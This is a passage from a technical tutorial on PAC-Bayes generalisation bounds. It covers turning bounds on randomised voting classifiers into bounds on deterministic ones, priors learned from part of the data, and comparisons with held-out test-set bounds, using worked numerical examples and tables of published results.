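The first inequality gives the factor of two at $t = 0$ and a factor of 1.19 at $t = 1$. However, at $t = 1$ a draw also fails on examples that it classifies correctly but with too small a margin, and reducing those failures takes a larger $\mu$, and so a larger KL divergence. The table gives the bound on $w$ from the first inequality, with the best $\mu$ for each entry. The last column assumes 100,000 examples with the same proportions of margins.

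| $t$ | Factor | Bound, 1000 examples | Bound, 100,000 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.246 | 0.064 |
| 0.5 | 1.45 | 0.231 | 0.052 |
| 1 | 1.19 | 0.236 | 0.046 |
| 1.5 | 1.07 | 0.255 | 0.045 |

The gain is small with 1000 examples because the KL divergence already adds a lot to the bound. To choose among the four rows after seeing the data, we must divide $\delta$ by four, which raises the bound of 0.231 to 0.233.

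### Counting disagreements on unlabelled data

If $w$ errs on an example, then either the Gibbs classifier errs too or the two disagree. So the true risk of $w$ is at most the Gibbs risk plus the probability of a disagreement. Estimating that probability takes only unlabelled examples, which are often easy to obtain.

Kääriäinen and Langford (2005), in *A Comparison of Tight Generalization Error Bounds*, state the resulting theorem, which Kääriäinen had proved. Let $B$ be an upper bound on the Gibbs risk that holds with probability at least $1-\delta/2$. Take $n$ unlabelled examples from the same source that played no part in choosing $w$ or the posterior, run both classifiers on each, and let $k$ be the number of disagreements. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

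$$R(w) \leq B + \overline{\mathrm{Bin}}(n, k, \delta/2).$$

The second term is the held-out bound with disagreements in place of errors. The probability is taken over the draw of both samples and the randomness of the Gibbs classifier.

In the running example at $\mu = 8$, the two classifiers disagree on about 2.9 per cent of inputs. With 29 disagreements on 1000 unlabelled examples, the second term is 0.041. The Gibbs bound at $\delta/2$ is 0.124, so the upper bound on the true risk of $w$ is 0.165 instead of 0.246. Kääriäinen and Langford warn that the $\mu$ with the lowest Gibbs bound may not be the best here. At $\mu = 10$ the Gibbs bound rises to 0.130, but the classifiers disagree on only 17 examples, so the sum falls to 0.157. We have to choose $\mu$ before looking at the unlabelled examples, though the training margins are a good guide to the number of disagreements.

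Apart from the slack added by estimating the disagreement, this sum is never larger than twice the Gibbs risk. Suppose the Gibbs classifier errs on an example with probability $a$. If $w$ is right there, the two classifiers disagree with probability $a$, so the sum and the doubled risk are both $2a$. If $w$ is wrong, they disagree with probability $1-a$, so the sum is $a + (1-a) = 1$, while the doubled risk is $2a$, which is at least 1. In the running example, however, most of the improvement over doubling comes from counting the gap of about 0.08 between the Gibbs bound and the empirical Gibbs risk once instead of twice.

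The theorem also applies to bounds other than PAC-Bayes bounds. Kääriäinen and Langford use it to transfer a bound from a random choice among cross-validation classifiers to the classifier trained on all the labelled data, and they compute the various bounds on benchmark datasets.

### Second moments of the vote

The factor-of-two bound uses only the average of $W(x,y)$, the share of the posterior that misclassifies an example. The vote errs when $W$ is at least one half, and how often that happens also depends on how $W$ varies around its average. If a different 40 per cent of the posterior's weight is wrong on each example, the Gibbs risk is 0.4 and the bound is 0.8, but the vote never errs.

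The C-bound takes the variation into account. *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (2015) describes it as combining the voters' average quality with their average disagreement. Let $d_Q$ be the probability that two independent draws from the posterior disagree on a fresh input. If $R(Q)$ is below one half, then

$$R(w) \leq 1 - \frac{(1-2R(Q))^2}{1-2d_Q} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(W)}{\operatorname{Var}(W) + (\frac12 - R(Q))^2}.$$

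The right-hand side comes from the Chebyshev–Cantelli inequality, which uses a variable's variance to limit how often the variable exceeds its mean by a given amount. In the 40 per cent example the variance is zero, so the bound is zero too.

A simpler, related bound uses $\mathbb E[W^2]$, the probability that two independent draws both err on the same example. Since $W \geq \frac12$ implies $4W^2 \geq 1$, the risk of $w$ is at most $4\,\mathbb E[W^2]$. *On the Disintegration of the Stochastic Majority Vote* (Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues, 2026) orders the three bounds by size. When the Gibbs risk is below one half and no larger than $d_Q$, the C-bound is the smallest and the factor-of-two bound is the largest. When the Gibbs risk exceeds $d_Q$, the factor-of-two bound is the smallest.

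On the training sample of the running example at $\mu = 8$, doubling gives 0.080, the squared version 0.0643 and the C-bound 0.0640. These are not yet guarantees, because the true moments are unknown. To bound $\mathbb E[W^2]$ we apply the PAC-Bayes theorem to pairs of classifiers, and a pair of independent draws has twice the KL divergence of a single draw. The best guarantee this gives is about 0.33, at a $\mu$ between 4 and 5, worse than the 0.246 from doubling.

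In Leblanc and Germain's experiments, too, the second-order bound was looser than the factor-two bound on all 12 datasets, and the C-bound was looser on all seven where they could compute it. But classifiers trained on the second-order bound often made fewer test errors. On a mushroom dataset, for instance, training on it gave a test error of 0.5 per cent and a bound of 20.6 per cent, compared with 4.8 and 12.2 per cent for the factor-two method. Training on the factor-two bound does not favour voters that make different errors, although a vote is better than its members because their errors differ.

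Earlier learning algorithms minimised the C-bound's value on the training sample. *Self-Bounding Majority Vote Learning Algorithms* (Viallard, Germain and colleagues, 2021) instead minimises a PAC-Bayes guarantee on the C-bound, so the trained vote comes with a valid bound on its error.

Another variant, the binomial bound, draws $N$ classifiers and doubles the probability that at least half of them err. A larger $N$ brings that probability closer to the risk of the vote, but the bound multiplies the KL divergence by $N$.

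### Bounds on a single draw

Instead of going back to the centre, we can draw one weight vector $v$ from the posterior, once, and use it for every prediction. This classifier is deterministic from then on. Its bound, due to Rivasplata and colleagues and often called a disintegrated bound, holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the sample and the draw together. With Maurer's constant it reads

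$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R(v)\,\big\|\,R(v)\big) \leq \frac1m\left(\ln\frac{Q(v)}{P(v)} + \ln\frac{2\sqrt m}{\delta}\right).$$

The proof is shorter than that of the original theorem because it skips both Jensen steps. The average of $e^{f_S(v)}$ over samples and draws from the prior is at most $2\sqrt m$. If we draw from the posterior instead, we multiply the exponential by $P(v)/Q(v)$. Applying Markov's inequality to the sample and the draw jointly then gives the bound.

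For the Gaussian posterior, the log ratio is $\mu^2/2 + \mu\zeta$, where $\zeta$ is the component of the noise along $w$ and has a standard normal distribution. At $\mu = 8$ the log ratio is usually between 24 and 40. If the drawn classifier makes 40 errors on 1000 training examples, the bound on its error, which involves no doubling, is 0.109, 0.119 or 0.130 when $\zeta$ is $-1$, 0 or 1 respectively.

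However, these numbers apply to $v$, not to $w$. In the thousand-dimensional example, a typical draw was 74 degrees away from $w$, and the draws made twice as many training errors as $w$ on average. We also can't draw several vectors and keep the one with the lowest bound unless we divide $\delta$ among them. Nor can we put $w$ into the formula in place of $v$, because $w$ wasn't drawn at random. The posterior may depend on the data in any way, but the rule that produces it must be fixed beforehand.

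A version of the bound by Viallard and colleagues replaces the log ratio with a Rényi divergence, which is related to the KL divergence. It compares the whole posterior with the whole prior, so it does not depend on which classifier is drawn. Bastian and colleagues use the Rényi divergence of order 1.5, which is $0.75\mu^2$ for the Gaussian posterior. With 40 errors and $\mu = 8$, the bound is 0.153.

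Bastian and colleagues apply both versions to weighted votes, drawing the whole weight vector from a Dirichlet distribution (a distribution over non-negative weights that add up to 1). In their experiments, the log-ratio version was consistently tighter. On all but one dataset, the single-draw bounds were somewhat looser than the best bounds for a vote redrawn at every prediction. The single-draw bounds were much tighter than the factor-two, binomial and second-order bounds, which were vacuous on a protein dataset.

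### Smooth losses and fairness

Doubling would be unnecessary if the loss were convex in the weights, because the loss at the centre of the posterior would then be at most the average loss over the posterior, by Jensen's inequality. The 0–1 loss is a step function, so it is not convex.

*Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, from June 2026, extends this approach to smooth losses that need not be convex. The difference between the loss at the centre and the average loss over the posterior is the Jensen gap. If $L_D$ is the true loss and $L_S$ the loss on the sample, then

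$$L_D(w) = L_S(w) + \Big[\mathbb E_Q L_D - \mathbb E_Q L_S\Big] + \Big[\text{true Jensen gap} - \text{Jensen gap on the sample}\Big].$$

A PAC-Bayes bound limits the first bracket. The paper limits the second for all weight vectors up to a fixed length $R$, and both limits shrink roughly as $1/\sqrt m$. For linear classifiers, the paper assumes that the examples have bounded length and that the loss is Lipschitz and smooth in the score, so neither the loss nor its slope can change abruptly.

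The 0–1 loss violates both conditions, so the theorem covers the error rate of a linear classifier only indirectly, through a smooth loss that is never below the 0–1 loss. For two classes, one such loss is $2/(1+e^{s})$, where $s = y\,w\cdot x$. In the running example, with inputs scaled to length 1, $w$ of length 8 and a posterior with unit variance, the average smooth loss on the training sample is 0.23, because correctly classified examples still incur some loss. With $R = 8$, the square-root version of the bound is about 0.69, which is vacuous for two balanced classes and far above the 0.246 from doubling. The advantages of the smooth approach are that gradient descent can minimise the loss in the bound and that the approach also applies to regression.

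Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers*, measure unfairness as the absolute difference between a classifier's risks on two groups of people. An upper bound on this difference requires a lower bound on one of the risks. The factor of two doesn't provide one, since $w$ may have zero risk even when the Gibbs risk is almost one half.

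The Gibbs classifier can also appear fair when the classifiers it draws from are not. Suppose one classifier is always wrong on group A and always right on group B, and another does the opposite. Drawing each with probability one half gives a risk of 0.5 on both groups, so the Gibbs classifier counts as perfectly fair, although both classifiers are as unfair as possible.

For the Gibbs classifier, the paper combines the upper and lower limits that the binary-kl bound gives for each group. For the deterministic classifier, it uses the exact relation between $R(w)$ and $R(Q)$, which requires lower and upper limits on $g_0$ and $g_1$, again obtained from the most even split of the voters' weights. The results apply directly to the 0–1 loss for Gaussian, Dirichlet or categorical posteriors (the last draws a single voter), provided the classifier is a weighted vote over a finite list of voters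 that each output $+1$ or $-1$.

Such a vote is a linear classifier on two-valued features, so the fairness bounds cover the 0–1 error of some linear classifiers. The experiments used simple threshold rules as voters, ten per feature, fixed without using the training data. The student classifier falls outside this setting because its marks are real-valued. Without a minimum distance from the boundary, the upper limit on $g_0$ is one half, and the lower limit on the risk of $w$ is zero whenever the Gibbs risk is below one half.

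## Learning the prior from part of the data

In the running example at $\mu = 8$, the KL divergence makes up 32 of the 42 nats in the numerator of the bound, because the posterior is centred 8 units from the origin, where the prior is centred. This prior favours no direction, although a few hundred examples are usually enough to tell roughly which directions classify well. Ambroladze, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor, in *Tighter PAC-Bayes Bounds*, therefore train a weight vector on one part of the data, centre the prior on it, and compute the bound on the rest.

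### A prior centred on a trained classifier

Suppose there are $m$ examples. Train a weight vector on the first $r$ of them, rescale it to length 1 and call it $u_1$. The prior is $P = \mathcal N(\eta u_1, I)$ for some length $\eta$, and the posterior is still $\mathcal N(\mu u, I)$. The calculation for a prior at the origin carries over and gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \tfrac12\|\mu u-\eta u_1\|^2 = \tfrac12\big(\mu^2+\eta^2-2\mu\eta\cos\theta\big),$$

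where $\theta$ is the angle between the two weight vectors. Setting $\eta = 0$ gives back $\mu^2/2$. The bound is the usual one with $m-r$ examples in place of $m$:

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R_2(Q)\,\big\|\,R(Q)\big) \leq \frac{\frac12\|\mu u-\eta u_1\|^2+\ln\frac{m-r+1}{\delta}}{m-r}.$$

Here $\hat R_2(Q)$ is the empirical Gibbs risk on the remaining $m-r$ examples only.

In the running example, suppose we learn the prior from the first 500 examples, and the other 500 have the same proportions of margins as before (450 at 0.3, 40 at 0.1 and 10 at $-0.1$). Suppose also that the KL divergence is 1 at $\mu = 20$. The empirical Gibbs risk is then 0.0214, the right-hand side is $(1+9.21)/500 = 0.0204$, and the bound on the true Gibbs risk is 0.064, compared with 0.123 before. Most of the gain comes from the larger scale, which makes the Gibbs classifier nearly deterministic. With the prior at the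 origin, the KL divergence at a scale of 20 would have been 200 nats.

A KL divergence of 1 is a strong assumption, because at $\eta = \mu = 20$ it requires the two weight vectors to be within about 4 degrees of each other. The next table varies the angle and keeps the margins fixed.

| Angle between $u$ and $u_1$ | KL at scale 20 | Bound at scale 20 | KL at scale 12 | Bound at scale 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
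| 4° | 1.0 | 0.064 | 0.4 | 0.071 |
| 10° | 6.1 | 0.078 | 2.2 | 0.077 |
| 20° | 24.1 | 0.120 | 8.7 | 0.094 |
| 40° | 93.6 | 0.248 | 33.7 | 0.151 |

At 40 degrees, both bounds are worse than the 0.123 from the uninformed prior. So the learned prior helps only if training on half the data gives nearly the same direction as training on all of it.

The best scale depends on the angle, but the user must fix the length $\eta$ without looking at the second part of the data, because a prior centred away from the origin is a different distribution for every $\eta$. This restriction doesn't apply to a prior centred at the origin, since rescaling it leaves the distribution over classifiers unchanged. The user can still choose the posterior's scale $\mu$ after seeing all the data.

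One remedy is a prior that mixes $J$ Gaussians of different lengths along $u_1$ with equal weights. The density of the mixture is at least $1/J$ times the density of each component, so the KL divergence from the mixture is at most $\ln J$ more than the KL divergence from the nearest component. Ten lengths add at most 2.3 nats, which raises the 0.064 to at most 0.071. Parrado-Hernández and colleagues also stretch a single Gaussian along $u_1$. If its centre is at 50 and its standard deviation in that direction is 50, the KL divergence along $u_1$ is at most about 3.9 nats for any length up to 100. The rest of the KL divergence comes only from the part of the posterior's centre that is perpendicular to $u_1$. In their experiments the two priors gave nearly identical bounds.

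### Why the first part must stay out of the bound

The theorem needs a prior that is independent of the sample. If we learn the prior from the first 500 examples, the other 500 are still an independent sample from the same distribution, so the theorem applies to them whatever the first 500 were.

The weight vector $w$ can still come from training on all 1000 examples, although Ambroladze and colleagues admit that this may look like cheating. The theorem covers every posterior, including those that depend on both parts, as long as the examples on which we compute the bound had no influence on the prior.

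Computing the same bound on all 1000 examples would give 0.050 instead of 0.064, but it would not be guaranteed to hold, because the prior was learned from half of them. To see how it can fail, suppose we have 500 examples with 1000 features each and labels decided by coin tosses. A linear classifier can usually fit them perfectly, although its true risk is 0.5. If we centre the prior on this classifier with a very large $\eta$ and let the posterior equal the prior, the KL divergence is zero. On 500 fresh examples the classifier makes about 250 errors, and the bound is correctly above 0.5. On all 1000 examples its empirical risk is about 0.25, and the formula gives 0.314, which is below the true risk.

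The prior also depends on how the data are split, so if we try ten random splits and report the lowest bound, we must compute each bound with $\delta/10$ in place of $\delta$.

### When the posterior equals the prior

If we put all the prior's mass on the single classifier $u_1$ and leave the posterior there, the KL divergence is zero and the theorem reduces to

$$\mathrm{kl}\Big(\frac{k}{m-r}\,\Big\|\,R(u_1)\Big) \leq \frac{\ln\frac{m-r+1}{\delta}}{m-r},$$

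where $k$ is the number of errors that $u_1$ makes on the second part. This is the Chernoff form of the held-out bound, except for the extra factor $m-r+1$ inside the logarithm. In this limiting case, then, the PAC-Bayes bound is a slightly weaker held-out bound.

Suppose that $u_1$ makes 10 errors on the second 500 examples. With $\delta = 0.05$, the possible bounds on its true risk are:

| Bound on the classifier trained on the first 500 | Value |
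| --- | --- |
| Exact binomial inversion | 0.034 |
| Chernoff form, $\ln(1/\delta)$ | 0.039 |
| PAC-Bayes, KL zero, $\ln(2\sqrt{500}/\delta)$ | 0.052 |
| PAC-Bayes, KL zero, $\ln(501/\delta)$ | 0.059 |

The extra logarithm pays for the freedom to choose any posterior, which this classifier does not use.

The held-out bound of 0.034 is about half the Gibbs bound of 0.064, and it applies to a deterministic classifier. Doubling the Gibbs bound to cover the deterministic classifier $w$ gives 0.129. However, the held-out bound holds only for $u_1$, which learned from 500 examples. It doesn't hold for $w$, which was trained on all 1000, including the examples on which we count the errors. With the learned prior, we can use the second part of the data both to improve the classifier and to bound its error. The bound increases with the KL divergence, which measures how much that part changed the classifier.

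### Results on real data

Ambroladze and colleagues trained support vector machines with Gaussian kernels on four standard datasets, using 50 random splits into 80 per cent training and 20 per cent test data. The bound chose the kernel width and the trade-off parameter $C$ from a grid of 15 values each. With half the training data reserved for the prior and ten prior lengths, the average Gibbs bound fell on all four:

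| Dataset | Training examples | Prior at the origin | Learned prior | Test error, learned prior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breast cancer | 455 | 0.334 | 0.306 | 0.072 |
| Image segmentation | 1848 | 0.254 | 0.184 | 0.056 |
| Waveform | 4000 | 0.198 | 0.151 | 0.089 |
| Ringnorm | 5920 | 0.212 | 0.109 | 0.026 |

With only one prior length, reserving half the data to learn the prior made the bound worse on every dataset, for example 0.265 instead of 0.212 on ringnorm. The lengths ranged from 1 to 100, so the one used was probably 1. A prior that close to the origin has almost no benefit to offset the loss of half the data.

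Each kernel width defines a different feature space and therefore a different prior, and the learned prior probably depended on $C$ as well. The paper doesn't mention dividing $\delta$ among these choices. Dividing it equally among all 225 grid points would add $\ln(225)/228 \approx 0.024$ to the right-hand side for breast cancer, the smallest dataset, which could cancel much of the improvement from 0.334 to 0.306. For the other three datasets it would add less than 0.006.

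Parrado-Hernández and colleagues repeated the comparison on five datasets with $\delta = 0.01$, again with half the training data for the prior and ten lengths. They also trained a "prior SVM", which penalises the distance of $w$ from the prior's centre instead of the usual length of $w$. The first three columns of bounds below are for the Gibbs classifier, and the test errors are for the deterministic one.

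| Dataset | Training examples | SVM, prior at the origin | SVM, learned prior | Prior SVM, learned prior | Test error, prior SVM | Test error, cross-validated SVM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 4496 | 0.148 | 0.088 | 0.037 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Waveform | 4000 | 0.190 | 0.151 | 0.128 | 0.086 | 0.087 |
| Pima | 614 | 0.390 | 0.411 | 0.386 | 0.246 | 0.251 |
| Ringnorm | 5920 | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.046 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
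| Spam | 3681 | 0.230 | 0.171 | 0.137 | 0.082 | 0.067 |

Training towards the prior tightened the bound further on all five data sets, and on four of them the test error stayed close to that of a cross-validated machine. Parrado-Hernández and colleagues describe the bounds as very close to the test errors, citing waveform, where the bound is about 13 per cent and the test error about 9. But the bound is for the Gibbs classifier, while the test error is for the deterministic one. Doubling the bound so that it covers the deterministic classifier gives about 26 per cent.

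Germain and colleagues ran the largest comparison, with $\delta = 0.05$, on the same 19 datasets on which they compared the kl objective with cross-validation. Besides minimising that objective on all the training data with the prior at the origin, they used half the data to build seven candidate priors, one for each value of $C$, and minimised the bound on the other half with $\delta/7$. Five of the results:

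| Dataset | Training examples | Gibbs bound, prior at the origin | Gibbs bound, learned prior | Test error, prior at the origin | Test error, learned prior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 0 against 8 | 500 | 0.191 | 0.062 | 0.015 | 0.011 |
| Letters, D against O | 500 | 0.314 | 0.090 | 0.043 | 0.033 |
| Adult | 1809 | 0.270 | 0.209 | 0.168 | 0.169 |
| Sonar | 104 | 0.579 | 0.547 | 0.269 | 0.173 |
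| Haberman | 144 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.273 | 0.267 |

The learned prior gave the smaller bound on 18 of the 19 datasets, all except Haberman, and the same happened with a Gaussian kernel. Test error with the learned prior was lower on 14 datasets and higher on five, but most of those differences were not statistically significant.

Splitting a small sample can loosen the bound, as it did on Haberman. With the prior at the origin and all 144 examples, the part of the right-hand side that does not involve the KL divergence is $5.75/144 = 0.040$. After the split, with 72 examples and $\delta/7$, it is $7.37/72 = 0.102$. The data have only three attributes and the labels are hard to predict, so the learned prior could not reduce the KL divergence by much. Pima, the other dataset on which the learned prior loosened the bound, is also small and noisy.

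### Recovering the first part of the data

The obvious objection to learning the prior from $r$ of the $m$ examples is that it shrinks the bound's denominator from $m$ to $m-r$. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) add in *Recursive PAC-Bayes* that the bound doesn't account for how much data went into the prior. A prior trained on ten examples enters the formula in the same way as one trained on ten thousand. Updating the prior several times as data arrive doesn't help either, because only the size of the last batch counts. Seldin, who co-wrote the paper, calls this a leaky pipeline.

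**Splitting in both directions.** Mhammedi, Grünwald and Guedj (2019), in *PAC-Bayes Un-Expected Bernstein Inequality*, learn a prior $P_1$ from the first part to use on the second, and a prior $P_2$ from the second part to use on the first. Their lemma for the binary-kl bound then has the whole sample in the denominator:

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R(Q)\,\big\|\,R(Q)\big) \leq \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_1)+\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_2)+\ln\frac{4\sqrt{r(m-r)}}{\delta}}{m}.$$

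When the two KL divergences are equal, this tightens the bound only through the logarithm, because their sum divided by $m$ equals one of them divided by $m/2$. In the running example, with a KL divergence of 1 in each direction and Maurer's constant throughout, the bound falls from 0.057 to 0.053. The lemma counts $\ln(1/\delta)$ only once. The more direct derivation lets the inequality for each half fail with probability $\delta/2$ and then adds the two, which counts it twice and gives 0.059. The main advantage is that the empirical risk now averages over all the examples, so it depends less on how the data happen to be split.

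**Comparing with a reference classifier.** The first part of the data can also supply a single reference classifier $c^*$, and the risk of the Gibbs classifier splits into

$$R(Q) = \big[R(Q)-R(c^*)\big] + R(c^*).$$

A held-out bound computed on the second part bounds $R(c^*)$ with no KL divergence. The bracket is the excess risk. On each example the excess loss is $1$ if only the drawn classifier errs, $-1$ if only the reference errs, and $0$ if both are right or both are wrong. When the two rarely disagree, the excess loss is nearly always $0$, so its average can be estimated precisely even if both classifiers make many errors. The ordinary binary-kl bound does not benefit from this, because it applies to losses between 0 and 1 and, after rescaling, does not account for the values clustering in the middle. *Split-kl and PAC-Bayes-split-kl Inequalities for Ternary Random Variables* (Wu and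 Seldin, 2022) bounds the positive and negative parts separately, each with its own binary kl.

The method helps when errors are common. Suppose the Gibbs classifier and the reference each err on 20 per cent of the 500 examples, the drawn classifier errs where the reference is correct on 0.2 per cent, and the KL divergence is 1. The direct bound is 0.276. With $\delta$ divided equally, the held-out bound on the reference is 0.238 and the bound on the excess is 0.025, for a total of 0.263. In the running example, where the Gibbs risk is only 0.021, the direct bound is better, at 0.057 against 0.061.

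Mhammedi and colleagues combine the reference classifier with priors learned from both halves of the data. They compared the resulting bound with the binary-kl bound with a prior centered at the origin, using logistic regression with Gaussian posteriors on eight datasets and $\delta = 0.05$. Their bound was tighter on the six larger datasets, for example 0.018 against 0.055 on mushroom (6500 examples, test error 0.002) and 0.195 against 0.234 on adult (24,130 examples, test error 0.168). It was looser on the two smallest, at 0.521 against 0.411 on Haberman and 0.185 against 0.159 on breast cancer.

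**The recursive method.** Wu and colleagues compare the posterior with the learned prior itself, scaled down by a factor $\gamma$ such as one half:

$$R(Q) = \big[R(Q)-\gamma R(P)\big] + \gamma R(P).$$

The learned prior $P$ is a prior for $Q$, but it is also a posterior relative to the uninformed prior at the origin. A posterior may depend on any of the data, so the ordinary theorem bounds $R(P)$ using all $m$ examples, including those in the first part, which trained $P$. Only the bracket needs examples that had no influence on $P$, and the user must choose $\gamma$ without looking at those examples.

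The same step can be repeated by splitting the data into $T$ parts, using the distribution from each step as the prior for the next, and dividing $\delta$ among the steps. Early steps have a large KL divergence because their priors are poor, but they also have the largest samples for the bound, and repeated multiplication by $\gamma$ shrinks their contribution. Late steps start from good priors, so their KL divergence is small. In the lecture slides *Recursive PAC-Bayes*, Seldin (2025) recommends parts that double in size. A little data is then enough to bring the prior into a good region, and half the sample remains for the last step.

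Wu and colleagues tested the method on randomised neural networks, with 60,000 training images and ten classes. On MNIST the results were:

| Method | Bound | Test error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uninformed prior | 0.457 | 0.335 |
| Prior learned from half the data | 0.408 | 0.371 |
| Learned prior and reference classifier | 0.192 | 0.151 |
| Recursive, 2 parts | 0.321 | 0.139 |
| Recursive, 8 parts | 0.158 | 0.097 |

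In the eight-part run, the bound was 0.612 after the first step and 0.166 after the seventh. The last step halved 0.166 and added an excess of 0.074, which gives the final bound up to rounding.

Splitting the data into two parts was not enough to beat the reference-classifier method there, and it would not help the linear running example either. If the first-step distribution has scale 8, the bound on its risk is about 0.120, and half of that is 0.060. The bound on the excess risk would then have to be below about 0.004 for the total to beat 0.064. For kernel machines, whose training time grows faster than linearly with sample size, Wu and colleagues point out that training several small models in sequence may take less time than training one large one.

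### Priors defined by the source

The theorem requires the prior to be independent of the sample, but the prior can be unknown as long as there is an upper bound on the KL divergence. The prior may therefore depend on the unknown source $D$, and no data needs to be set aside.

Parrado-Hernández and colleagues centre such a prior on $\eta w_p$, where $w_p$ is the average of $y\,x$ over the source (or of $y\,\Phi(x)$ with a kernel). It points from the negative examples towards the positive ones. Nobody can compute $w_p$, but the sample average $\hat w_p$ is close to it. If no example is longer than 1, the distance between them is at most

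$$\beta = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\left(2+\sqrt{2\ln\frac2\delta}\right)$$

with probability at least $1-\delta/2$. By the triangle inequality, the KL divergence is then at most $\frac12\big(\|\mu u-\eta\hat w_p\|+\eta\beta\big)^2$, and the bound uses all $m$ examples with $\delta/2$ in the logarithm.

For 1000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, $\beta$ is 0.149. This small value still matters because $\hat w_p$ is an average of vectors that point in many directions, so it is short and needs a large $\eta$ to reach a useful scale. In the running example, where the examples have length 1, $\hat w_p$ has length 0.276. In the most favourable case, where $w$ points exactly along $\hat w_p$, a scale of 8 needs $\eta = 29$. The allowance for not knowing $w_p$ then adds 9.3 nats by itself, and the bound is 0.092. On all five datasets in the table above, this prior gave a tighter bound than the prior at the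 origin. It beat the prior learned from half the data on waveform (0.133) and Pima (0.352) but lost on the other three, by a wide margin on ringnorm (0.194 against 0.110).

Rivasplata and colleagues use a centre that suits the training algorithm better, the average weight vector that the algorithm would produce over all possible samples of size $m$. The KL divergence then depends on how far the weight vector from this sample lies from that average. The distance is small if the algorithm is stable, meaning that replacing one training example barely moves the weight vector. For a support vector machine that minimises $\frac\lambda2\|w\|^2$ plus the average hinge loss, on examples of length at most 1, one replacement moves $w$ by at most $2/(\lambda m)$. A concentration inequality for vectors turns this into

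$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) \leq \frac{2}{\sigma^2\lambda^2m}\left(1+\sqrt{\tfrac12\ln\tfrac1\delta}\right)^2$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. The resulting bound on the Gibbs risk holds with probability at least $1-2\delta$.

Whether the prior is useful depends on the value of $\lambda$ in this formula. Take 1000 examples, $\delta = 0.05$, a weight vector of length 2 and $\sigma = 0.25$, which corresponds to $\mu = 8$. With the prior at the origin, the KL term is 32 nats. With the stability prior, the upper limit on the KL term is 16 nats at $\lambda = 0.1$, 63 at $\lambda = 0.05$ and about 1600 at $\lambda = 0.01$. This limit doesn't depend on the actual weight vector, so it grows as regularisation weakens, even if the trained classifier is stable.

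The experiments followed this pattern. On Pima, the stability bound was tighter than the bound with the prior at the origin almost everywhere for $C$ below 0.5 (a small $C$ means a large $\lambda$). On ringnorm, it was tighter only for some kernel widths, and for large $C$ it was loose on both datasets. The stability bound was better for choosing parameters on ringnorm, where the classifier chosen with it had a test error of about 0.12, much lower than that of the classifier chosen with the prior at the origin. Rivasplata and colleagues showed results for one random split and reported that other splits gave similar results.

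In *Tuning the Distribution Dependent Prior in the PAC-Bayes Framework based on Empirical Data*, Oneto, Ridella and Anguita define the prior in terms of the data-generating distribution and the posterior in terms of the sample, as Catoni does. They show that they can also use the sample to tune both distributions.

*On the Role of Data in PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2020) gives an example in which the final weights vary so much from one training sample to another that even a prior built with full knowledge of the data distribution yields a vacuous bound. The earliest training examples have the largest influence on the weights, so a prior that also uses those examples already accounts for the part of the variation they cause, and it yields a non-vacuous bound.

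## How PAC-Bayes bounds compare with held-out bounds in experiments

A fair comparison between a PAC-Bayes bound and a held-out bound gives both methods the same labelled examples in total, uses the same $\delta$, and applies both bounds to the same classifier. Splitting the data 70/30 and computing a held-out bound on the 30 per cent and a PAC-Bayes bound on the 70 per cent breaks the first condition. The held-out method uses all the data, for training and testing together, but the PAC-Bayes method uses only 70 per cent, even though it doesn't need a held-out set.

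In the running example, suppose we have 1000 labelled examples and $\delta = 0.05$. With the prior at the origin and all 1000 examples, the PAC-Bayes bound is 0.123 for the Gibbs classifier and 0.246 for the deterministic one. If we instead train on 800 examples and hold out 200, and the resulting classifier still errs on 2 per cent of examples, it makes 4 errors on the 200 and the held-out bound is 0.045. The held-out bound would exceed 0.123 only if the classifier made at least 17 errors (8.5 per cent), and 0.246 only if it made at least 39 (19.5 per cent). So each PAC-Bayes bound is tighter only if training on 800 examples instead of 1000 raises the error rate from 2 per cent to at least the corresponding level.

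The condition about the classifier is harder to meet because the two methods directly bound the error of different classifiers. The held-out bound covers a deterministic classifier trained on part of the data, and the PAC-Bayes bound covers a Gibbs classifier centred on one trained on all of it. We can compare the bounds as they are, or convert both to bounds for the deterministic classifier trained on all the labelled data. To convert each bound, we add a bound on how often its classifier disagrees with that one, estimated from unlabelled examples.

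### Support vector machines on small data sets

Langford trained support vector machines with a Gaussian kernel on eight two-class problems with real-valued features from the UCI repository, a public collection of data sets. The data sets had between 145 and 1428 examples. With $\delta = 0.01$ and a 70/30 split, Langford first computed the margin bound on the 70 per cent and the exact held-out bound on the 30 per cent. Langford noted that this comparison was unfair, since a tight training bound would make the held-out set unnecessary, and recomputed the margin bound on all the data. It improved somewhat but was still not competitive with the held-out bound.

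The margin bound was at least informative, unlike earlier margin bounds, which Langford describes as too loose for practical use. But the comparison favored it, because the held-out bound covered the deterministic classifier, while Langford plotted the margin bound for the Gibbs classifier without doubling it.

At these sample sizes, a margin bound can hardly be tighter than a held-out bound. With $\delta = 0.01$, if all 145 examples in the smallest data set had a normalised margin of 0.3, the bound on the Gibbs classifier would be 0.26 at the best scale. A classifier with no errors on the 44 examples held out in a 30 per cent split has a held-out bound of 0.10, and even 16 held-out examples without an error give a bound below 0.26.

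### Both bounds on the same classifier

Kääriäinen and Langford made a more thorough comparison, with $\delta = 0.01$ and results averaged over ten random runs. In each run they removed the labels from 10 per cent of the data to get an unlabelled sample, and gave every method the other 90 per cent as labelled data. They also measured error rates on the unlabelled sample, using its true labels, but this does not affect any of the bounds.

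The held-out method trained on nine tenths of the labelled data and tested on the remaining tenth. The PAC-Bayes method trained on all of it and put the prior at the origin. Two other methods reuse the data:

- Bagging draws ten samples from the labelled data with replacement, each as large as the original, and trains a classifier on each. A sample misses about 37 per cent of the examples, and these serve as the held-out set for its classifier.
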